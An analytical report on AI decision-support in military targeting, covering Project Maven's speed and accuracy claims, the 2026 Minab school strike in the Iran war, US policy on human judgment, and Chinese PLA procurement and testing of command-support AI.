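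The language model in Maven has been Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the company is challenging in court, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, Maven would use. Officers who had learned to recognise Claude's mistakes could therefore enter a crisis with a different model.

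### How much faster

The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise, according to the Department of War, and now takes place three times a year. Soldiers practise the whole process of finding, choosing and attacking targets, first in simulations and finally with live fire at practice targets. In a recent exercise, a rocket launcher received targeting data through Maven while an aircraft was carrying it to its firing position.

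Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. To learn how the army had developed the software, Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They did not set out to measure its speed, and the study doesn't give the number of targets either cell handled or the time each one took. The 2003 cell was also fighting a real war, while the Maven cell worked in exercises, with sensors and networks that had improved over two decades. The comparison is good evidence that far fewer people can now do this work, but it doesn't show how much faster they do it.

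According to Manson's book, as quoted by CSIS, an unnamed NGA official makes a larger claim, that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and language models add a further fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is fiftyfold, and an eight-hour process would take 48 minutes with computer vision and under ten minutes with both. If people had spent 30 of the original 480 minutes on legal checks and approval, they would now have to finish that work in under ten minutes too. So either people are deciding much faster, or the official was describing only part of the process or the number of targets handled at once. The published claim doesn't include a baseline time or method that would show which is true.

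Other figures clearly count targets. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after adopting tools from a Pentagon experiment. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) also reports that a team from the 18th Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in support of a real operation, and that officials thought this could grow to 5,000 with more advanced AI. Processing more targets a day doesn't by itself mean that commanders have less time for each one, because several targets can be processed at once.

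The evidence on time comes mostly from people who promote Maven. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Stanley says that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite pictures now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. Manson describes a more extreme case from the early months of the war in Ukraine, when American staff used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed what they found to the Ukrainians, who sometimes acted on it within seconds.

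The tools seem to save time mostly in collecting information, which should in principle leave people more time to think. Cukor recalls that before these tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. On those figures, an analyst spent about 14 minutes of an eight-hour day on analysis. Software that took over even half of the collecting would free almost four hours.

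Army leaders want to use that time to make more decisions. Their goal is for firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack and which to dismiss, though nobody has reported reaching it. At that rate, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention if 20 people shared the work equally, or 3.6 seconds if one commander had to approve them all. The goal shows that an army can use faster software to handle more targets without spending more time on each one, and may even spend less.

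### How accurate

No results from an independent test of Maven's accuracy appear to have been published. The project hired a contractor to test its software continuously, but only scattered figures have become public. The first program reportedly reached about 80 per cent accuracy within a week of entering use in 2017. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team found such comparisons difficult, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also called the comparison unfair, because software can search areas far too large for any person.

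Accuracy fell sharply in unfamiliar places. Programs that had become good enough in the desert scored 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, and between 10 and 30 per cent in Ukraine. There, the software failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, which made it useless for assessing damage. Accuracy began to recover after the companies retrained the software on new satellite pictures, but a commander might not have time for that in the first days of a war over Taiwan.

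Human validation addresses only half of this problem. An analyst reviewing the yellow boxes can quickly reject a wrong label, but the boxes don't show what the software missed. If it finds three of the ten launchers in an area, the analyst can find the other seven only by searching the images without help, which is the slow work Maven was supposed to replace. A fast process with a careful human check can therefore still miss most of the launchers.

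Soldiers can also judge well when to stop trusting the software. Probasco found that some operators switched off programs when their accuracy declined. In another case, soldiers noticed that changing weather had made a program less accurate and worked with its developers to improve it. These soldiers had trained with the system repeatedly, often with the companies' engineers beside them. Most of Maven's newer users are unlikely to have that kind of help.

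### From one program to a joint network

Maven has become central to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's much broader effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the US armed services and those of allies. CJADC2 is not a single system. When the effort began in 2019, officials spoke of linking every sensor to every shooter. A senior Air Force official told GAO that most people now regard that idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. An October 2024 document instead lists 12 things the connected systems should be able to do, such as tracking targets continuously, proposing courses of action and choosing the best ones.

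In April 2025, after a review lasting more than two years, GAO reported that the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investment in CJADC2 or measuring its progress. GAO had interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each running their own projects without sharing enough of what they learned from experiments. Many operations centres still relied on what officials call the "swivel chair", in which an analyst reads data from one screen and types it into another system. The Pentagon agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations and partly agreed with the third, to set up such a framework.

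Some of the delays GAO found have little to do with software. Staff often classify information too strictly, and the classification can be hard to change later. Allies must also agree to share data with each other. If Australia and Japan have no such agreement, the United States cannot put them on the same network, even if it shares data with both. In a Taiwan crisis, US officials would want to consult Japan and perhaps Australia using a shared picture of the situation. Even if Maven produced that picture in minutes, the allies might wait hours for permission to see it.

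In a memo of 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which gives it its own budget line. In it, he called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" for CJADC2, the joint command network (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*). The Pentagon asked Congress for $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for planning and coordinating strikes. In June, Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

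A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it matters a great deal what kind of program Maven becomes. At present it can serve mainly to share intelligence and suggest targets for people to review, but it could also become the system commanders use to run their forces. An error, outage or cyberattack could then affect many headquarters at once, and few would have a separate system to check Maven against.

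Maven was already in use at every combatant command in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official said at a conference that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The official linked the growth to the war in Iran, where Maven helped US forces strike thousands of targets. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands. About 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer, and Marines now file routine situation reports through it (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

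Tens of thousands of people seem to have started using Maven before the armed services had decided how to teach it. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop in the spring that there was no formalized training because Maven was not yet a program of record. The number of users doesn't show how much they rely on the software.

### Indo-Pacific Command and the problem of cut links

Indo-Pacific Command would run US operations in a crisis with China. Project Maven began with China in mind, but its team had great difficulty persuading the command to use AI. Manson suspects that existing contracts and rival programs were part of the reason. The command now uses Maven, and a 2024 contract with Palantir listed the command among the first five it would cover. The command has also worked with the Pentagon on a prototype of the Joint Fires Network, which gives commanders a shared, constantly updated picture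 of targets and lets them plan and carry out strikes across services and allied forces.

Little is publicly known about how well these systems work in the Pacific. When DefenseScoop asked about Maven in 2026, the command gave no comment. There appear to be no published timings from its exercises comparable to the Scarlet Dragon figures. The Philippine results, which were poor, are the clearest evidence from the region.

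The Maven team has tried to improve how well its software recognises ships. In 2023 it began collecting many pictures of Chinese vessels, and in the summer of 2025 it showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a program that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy is still well below what anyone wants. On a drone boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking.

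The software would have to be most accurate during a quarantine or an unannounced exercise, when merchant ships, fishing boats and coast guard vessels would still be in the same waters and firing at the wrong one could start a war. Some officials argue that errors matter less at sea because US forces could treat everything in a certain area as hostile once a war has begun and civilian ships have left. That might be true of the later stages of a war, but it doesn't apply to a quarantine or an exercise.

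The speed claims also depend on communications. Maven needs links from the sensors to its computers, from its computers to the people who check the results, and from those people to the weapons. China could try to jam or cut any of these links. If a ship lost its connection completely, its crew would know and could fall back on their own radar and older procedures, which take longer. Losing only some of the feeds may be more dangerous, because the map would still look complete even though some positions were old.

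A warship moving at 20 knots can be anywhere within about 18 km of its last known position after half an hour. After three hours the distance is 111 km, and the search area is nearly 39,000 square kilometres, larger than Taiwan. Software that chooses a weapon in one minute instead of ten helps little when the ship's position is three hours old. The staff can find the ship again or wait for the link to return, but either option uses up the time Maven saved. They could also fire at the old position, or at whatever ship is now closest to it.

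In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called secure computing power one of the department's biggest challenges and said it needed computers in the main theatres and in containers close to front-line forces. *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (Tucker, 2026) describes a pilot program in the Pacific with a similar aim. Local computers would keep the software running if the connection to the United States failed, but they could not replace images from a satellite or drone whose signal could not get through. The gains reported from North Carolina and the Middle East are therefore closer to an upper limit for the Taiwan Strait than to a forecast.

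### What US policy requires of human judgment

The main US rule on human control of weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version was still current in July 2026, when Tan (2026) called for an update to its definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

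The directive does not seem to cover standalone decision support systems. It exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven finds targets and ranks weapons but is not itself a weapon. Michael Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told reporters that the directive was about autonomous weapons, which he said were not the same as AI (Breaking Defense, 2023). The boundary is less clear for software built into a weapon. The directive does apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which may find and rank targets as long as an operator selects the ones to attack. Probasco calls the directive the most important policy guiding the military's use of AI, so its principles may influence how people use Maven even where its rules don't apply.

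Even where the directive applies, its requirement for an appropriate level of judgment is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive explains neither what that level is nor who decides. The requirement sets no minimum time for a decision, so an officer who approves a target in four seconds might satisfy it as well as one who studies the target for an hour. It also doesn't require the officer to look at anything except the software's output.

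Congress may extend the requirement to attack planning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes proposals in the annual defence bill that would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercised appropriate judgment. A Senate panel has also approved more detailed rules for autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would need a way to step in or stop the system, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Only the planning proposals would cover tools like Maven, but they don't define appropriate judgment.

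## The combat record: Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The war against Iran tested Maven on a larger scale than any exercise had. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the software's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One strike that day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Another hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation of the school strike, so most of the evidence about what went wrong comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters.

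### A thousand targets in a day

The White House says US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* lists among them more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets connected with industry. Maven supported almost all of the US strikes. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, puts the total number of US strikes at 13,500.

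A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at once, and staff had prepared some of the targets long before the war. If 50 teams had shared the first day's targets equally and worked around the clock, each would have had 72 minutes per target. The number of teams and the time spent on each step (detection, validation, legal review and approval) are not public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a claim that AI can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", without a breakdown by step. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets was "exceedingly small", but he didn't give a figure.

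Software may also have done some of the work that the Pentagon's public descriptions assign to people. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer can reject such a draft, but may find it easier to agree when there are hundreds of targets to review and each already comes with an argument for attacking.

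Human commanders approved the strikes. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Nobody has publicly named the officer who approved the strike on the school or described what that officer saw on the screen.

In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. But in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. Maven had helped them hit targets quickly, but leaders had to judge separately whether hitting those targets would end the war.

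### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building in Minab was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's clerical government. Satellite pictures from 2013 show both on the same site. By 2016 a fence separated them. Between those years, according to the law and policy website Just Security, workers also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. A picture from December 2025 shows many people playing in the yard, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026), which summarized CNN's reporting.

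The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to US commands, still listed the building as military. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

One analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account for *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, and said the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

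There was one more chance to catch the mistake, because two target databases, MIDB and MARS, carried warnings that staff needed to update the information on Iranian targets before using it. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that the warnings were built into the platform on which staff developed targets. Senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

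According to Xinhua's summary of an earlier CNN report, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts couldn't check everything, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. When the war began, they still hadn't updated many lower-priority targets, including the site in Minab. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that staff had added hundreds of locations to the target list in the weeks before the attack, though it is unclear whether the school was among them.

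The analysts' order of work made sense if the deadline was fixed, but it meant that the least urgent targets got the least checking. Because a building can't move, commanders could have left the site off the first day's list, had someone look at a recent picture, and attacked the actual base a day or two later. They would have given up some surprise, since the base's personnel might have left. Still, the decision window for this target was much longer than a missile's flight time. Deliberation time ran out because leaders had set a date for the war and wanted more targets than their staff could check by then.

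The checking would not have been an enormous job. If an analyst needs 30 minutes (an invented figure) to compare a target with recent pictures, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. They would need about 13 shifts for 13,000.

### The strike and the count of the dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. According to the Associated Press's reconstruction, teachers in Minab started calling parents to collect their children, and state media announced at 10:15 that schools were closing. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45. Other accounts collected by the London research group Airwars (2026) put it between about 11:15 and 11:30. At least two missiles hit the school and a neighbouring pharmacy when many parents had not yet arrived. Evidence from the site points to American Tomahawk cruise missiles.

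Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and gives an upper estimate of 168. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County replaced an earlier figure of 168 with a final toll of 156, which included 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old foetus. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian authorities had told the New York Times in March that at least 175 people died. Cohen cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182, but other reports use 168 as the total for children and adults together. The counts based on names are the lower ones, and they agree closely.

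### Old data or too much trust in software

Many early critics blamed AI, and Claude in particular, for the Iran school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, found that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error. Officials similarly told The New York Times (2026) that the preliminary inquiry had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were at fault, but that new technology was an unlikely cause. Baker (2026) takes this view furthest in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, arguing that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that people caused the strike through choices they had made over many years.

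AI has a larger part in Bloomberg's investigation, published in September. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon review described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) adds late updates to satellite images and describes the AI problem as excessive trust. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

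The September account probably deserves more weight because its sources knew what the review had found, whereas the March articles appeared before the investigators had submitted their report. But nearly all the sources are anonymous, and the people responsible for the software, the data and the campaign each have a reason to blame one of the others.

The two explanations lead to different predictions:

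| Question | If old data was the main cause | If overreliance was the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Would the strike have happened without Maven? | Probably | Less likely, because staff would have examined the site themselves |
| Where would other mistakes occur? | At fixed, low-priority sites with old records | Wherever the software was wrong, even with fresh data |
| Would more review time help? | Only if reviewers also got new information | Yes, if they used it to question the software's output |
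| What would prevent a repeat? | Recent pictures and connected databases | Independent checks and a slower pace |

History supports the first prediction about old data and shows that armed forces can bomb the wrong building without AI. In 1999, long before Maven, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its former address. Some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

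Overreliance could explain why nobody compared the target with a recent picture before the strike, although the signs of a school were visible from above. If Maven based its recommendation on the DIA's entry, an officer who saw both had only one piece of evidence, but it would have looked like two. Overreliance is harder to reconcile with the warnings in the databases, which a commander who trusted the machines too much should have heeded. Instead, commanders overrode a correct warning because they were in a hurry. They could still have trusted the target list too much while ignoring the notice that it was out of date.

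Outsiders have little prospect of testing the other predictions. They would need error rates for comparable targets with and without Maven, the time reviewers spent on each target, and the share of the software's suggestions that reviewers rejected. Maven supported nearly all the strikes, so there are hardly any targets struck without it to compare. The military may not have the records either. When Airwars and The Independent asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

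An older case shows more directly how AI can prompt a mistaken attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, about 300 metres from the compound. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two farm labourers and maimed a third, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was inside and had little time to find out during the raid. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths in the article's title is weaker evidence that AI made things worse, because a comparison over time can't easily separate the software's effect from changes in where and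 how heavily US forces were bombing.

Both explanations are probably partly right about Minab. Suppose that 1 per cent of the records on a list of 1,000 targets are dangerously out of date. A careful review that catches nine of these ten errors leaves one mistaken strike, while a hurried review that catches half leaves five. If faster software then lets the staff produce 10,000 targets, with the same error rate and the same hurried review, there are 50. The number of mistaken strikes therefore depends on how many records are out of date and how well the list is reviewed. Even if every error is human, the software affects the length of the list and the time available to review it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that simply copies existing military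 tasks can speed up that kind of error.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more open-source information, such as evidence of civilian activity near a target. Staff must follow stricter procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorizes a strike.

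In effect, the command responded to a failure that involved AI by using more AI, which is reasonable for this kind of mistake. A program that compares old and new pictures of thousands of buildings could detect a new fence or a painted sports field, without leaving low-priority sites until last. The open-source information may be even more useful, because the school had been online for years and a school's own web pages wouldn't carry over errors from a DIA database.

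Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so a known error can stay in the official record, as happened after 2019. The new flags also work only if commanders are willing to wait. The old system already warned them that the data was out of date, and they went ahead. Stricter review procedures might change that, but no published results show whether they have or how much time they add. Some defence officials and outside experts still expect old or wrong intelligence to cause deadly mistakes.

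The Pentagon had weakened a check that didn't depend on Maven. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Staff already knew these lists were out of date. An updated list may or may not have included the school in Minab, but updating it would have given someone outside the targeting staff a reason to look.

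Commanders also had little chance to learn from the investigation during the war. Cohen's sources say that Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although it could have helped those still planning strikes. They also say that nobody had ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review by early July. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review. The investigators had submitted their findings in April, and the command had held them since.

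### What carries over to the Pacific

Old records would be a problem in any large campaign. Plans for a war with China would cover ports, airfields and command posts, and some of these sites will have changed since an analyst last described them. The records on China may be better than those on Iran. According to the New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to countries such as China and North Korea. But if leaders wanted many targets quickly, analysts would again have to choose what to check first. They would probably start with mobile missile launchers, as they did in February, and leave the fixed sites until later.

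The pressure on staff could carry over too. A faster system didn't make targeting calmer in the Iran war, because leaders asked for more targets. This suggests that people won't automatically use the time software saves to think. But the political decision to attack had already been made in that war, and a president trying to avoid a war over Taiwan might use the time very differently.

Most of the speed gains are less likely to carry over to a Taiwan Strait or South China Sea crisis. US forces chose when the war with Iran would begin and had spent years preparing targets. Iran also posed less of a threat than China does to the satellites, data links and bases Maven depends on. Much of the first day's work was carrying out a plan. In the first hours after an unplanned collision near Scarborough Shoal, US forces would have no approved target list to work through, and would mainly need to know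 what the other crew had meant to do.

The greatest difference is that the first shot in a confrontation between US and Chinese ships might start a war. A mistaken strike during the Iran war could kill a great many people, but the United States and Iran were already at war. A commander in an open war might tolerate a review process that lets through one mistake in a thousand targets, but that process would be a poor guide to whether to fire the first missile at a Chinese ship. Because Washington and its ally started the Iran war deliberately, it also provides little evidence of how often AI tools would lead leaders into a war they did not want.

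Beijing may conclude from the first 24 hours, when the attack hit 1,000 targets and killed Iran's head of state, that striking first can gain a lot. In Schelling's model, that belief lowers the level of fear at which a government should attack. China is far better able than Iran to protect its forces and retaliate, and the months of fighting that followed are a reason to doubt that a successful first day wins a war. But Chinese leaders would still have reason to worry more about a surprise attack and to want faster warning of one.

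A mistaken strike in the Pacific would also call for a quick explanation. US officials knew within days that old information had caused the strike in Minab, according to one of CNN's sources. Yet in late June President Trump was still telling reporters, "I don't think it was us." By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Cooper came closest to an admission, testifying that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. In 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. Even a month would be far too long after a strike on a Chinese coast guard ship, because Beijing would probably choose its response within days.

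## Chinese documents: what the PLA is buying, testing and worried about

Most of what the public knows about Maven comes from auditors, reporters and officials willing to talk. The PLA has no auditor that publishes its findings, and its officers rarely speak to foreign reporters, so outsiders rely mostly on what Chinese military institutions put in writing.

| Document | What it can show | What it leaves open |
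|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | What PLA units want to buy and how soon | Whether anyone delivered it and whether it worked |
| Military journals | What researchers are working on and what worries them | What the forces actually use |
| Official media | What the leadership allows into print | What officers privately think |
| Published tests | A result under particular conditions | Whether any combat unit has the system |

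Censorship affects the last three, and classified projects appear in none of them. Displays by arms makers add little because they only show outsiders what is for sale. Defense One (2025) reports that the state-owned company Norinco showed an AI-enabled brigade and a digital command system at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, and that Chinese analysts claimed such brigades were ahead of American ones.

### Why the PLA wants to decide faster

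Chinese leaders divide the modernization of the PLA into three overlapping stages. Mechanization means modern ships, aircraft and vehicles, informatization means linking them through digital networks, and intelligentization means building AI into sensing, command and weapons. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organization RAND, explains how the first two stages create a need for the third. Modern weapons and networks produce more data than any staff can read, and the PLA wants AI to sort it and speed up decisions.

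Speed matters even more because of how the PLA expects to fight. The Pentagon thinks the PLA's main theory of war is system-destruction warfare, which means paralysing an opponent by striking the sensors, communication networks and command posts that let its forces work together. The accompanying operational concept is multi-domain precision warfare. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA would use AI to find the weak points in an opponent's systems and help strike them.

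An invented example shows why this rewards fast command. Three relay stations connect American sensors to American ships. Any one of them can keep the network running, and a crew needs an hour to restore a damaged station. If Chinese staff arrange one strike at a time and need 40 minutes for each, they hit the stations after 40, 80 and 120 minutes. The first station is working again after 100 minutes, before the third is hit, so the network never fails. If they need only 15 minutes per strike, they hit all three stations within 45 minutes, and the network is down until the first is restored at 75 minutes.

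Two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, have proposed a targeting system that resembles a taxi app. Commanders would publish a list of targets in real time without assigning weapons to them beforehand. Software would then compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and close the kill chain on its own. Maven also ranks weapons, but a person chooses which one to use.

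The proposal comes from an article and is not doctrine. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles that PLA-affiliated journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. They found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up the decision loop, with no concrete applications or results. The articles on logistics were much more practical, with local units describing how they used AI to manage warehouses.

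### What the PLA asks companies to build

Probasco and colleagues, at CSET, studied more than 9,000 AI-related PLA procurement notices from 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used the model to translate them, and read a large subset themselves, consulting the original Chinese for those they analysed. Their definition of "AI-related" includes robots, virtual reality and data collection, so not all of the notices are for decision tools. They did not count the notices by purpose, because many were vague or fitted several categories. The notices are no longer online and the study gives no references to individual ones, so its quotations are hard to check.

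In some of the notices, the PLA sought software to help commanders directly. One was for a tool to help operational-level commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". Another was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking, the early steps of the kill chain, and a few concerned damage assessment.

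The PLA also wants software that would forecast unrest, political tension or natural disasters from news, social media posts and business data. One notice was for a program that would tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict their "future direction".

A program that reads the news could badly mislead Chinese analysts in a Taiwan crisis. If 200 websites reprint one agency story about an American carrier leaving port, the program may count 200 signs of mobilization. It may also give a senator's angry post the same weight as a presidential statement. Analysts could correct for this if they knew how the program weighed its sources. Probasco and colleagues worry that if Beijing comes to rely on such tools, Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals, because software will have processed a message before any Chinese leader considers it. They recommend that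 the two governments discuss responsible use of decision support, though they doubt that binding agreements will follow.

The PLA repeatedly seeks tools for finding American ships and submarines. In several notices, it asks for software that merges data from different sensors to track surface vessels. Many others concern normal traffic patterns, which a program can learn from the position signals that most merchant ships broadcast. To find submarines, the PLA wants AI that recognises them by their sound, maps of background noise, and forecasts of water temperature, which affects sonar. US submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan.

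As in Schelling's model, better detection could either worsen a crisis or calm it. The PLA would be more tempted to launch a surprise attack if it could reliably find American carriers, but it would have less to fear if it could see that none were approaching.

Most of the budgets were fairly small, the buyers often wanted results within three to six months, and none of the notices was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail, which seems right. In six months a company can adapt an existing program, but it can hardly test a tool for predicting political crises, because there may not be a single crisis in that time. The notices are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but not of what it has.

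A separate study supports the view that the PLA has actually bought some of the AI it wants. In *Artificial Eyes*, written for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judges that the PLA has probably procured generative AI for intelligence work, and that these tools very likely draw on both foreign and Chinese models.

### A software staff officer for a battalion

The most specific public claim about Chinese decision speed comes from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. On 12 March 2026, the journal *Command Control & Simulation* published a paper by a team under Bo Huang, a research scientist at the university. The paper describes an AI agent that works beside a battalion commander and does part of a staff officer's job. The fullest account in English is CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026). The agent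 uses large language models to combine reports from many sources and filter out noise, then shows the commander where the main dangers are and what information is still missing.

The researchers tested the agent in a simulated amphibious landing, in which troops and armour pushed inland from a beach. They compared it with five military experts, who had served for 12 years on average and had experience in amphibious warfare research. With the agent, the command team acted 43 per cent faster. When simulated jamming disrupted communications, the agent recalled vital data with more than 90 per cent accuracy, which the human commanders could not match.

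News reports differ on what the 43 per cent speed gain compares. The body of CW Pakistan's article says the command team became faster "than before", which suggests a comparison between people with the agent and people without it. Its headline and The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* both say the system beat human commanders. The first version is more plausible, since the agent advises a commander and does not issue orders. The reports also differ on the 90 per cent figure, which CW Pakistan describes as a measure of how well the agent remembered data and The Defense Post as a measure of how well it identified relevant information.

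"43 per cent faster" could mean two things. If the team used to need 30 minutes, a 43 per cent cut in time leaves about 17 minutes, but working at 1.43 times the old speed leaves 21. More importantly, the figure seems to cover the whole loop, from incoming reports to action, so it doesn't show which part got shorter. Suppose the officers had spent 20 of the 30 minutes reading reports and ten deliberating. If the agent cut the reading to seven minutes, they could finish in 17 and still deliberate for ten. They could also finish in 17 by reading for 15 minutes and deliberating for only two, because the screen had already shown them where the danger was, but then they would have relied on the machine for much of their judgment.

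None of the news accounts gives a score for the quality of the decisions. With only five experts, one unusually slow or quick person could noticeably change the result. If the agent recalls 90 per cent of 50 vital facts, it loses five or gets them wrong, and a commander would need to know which five.

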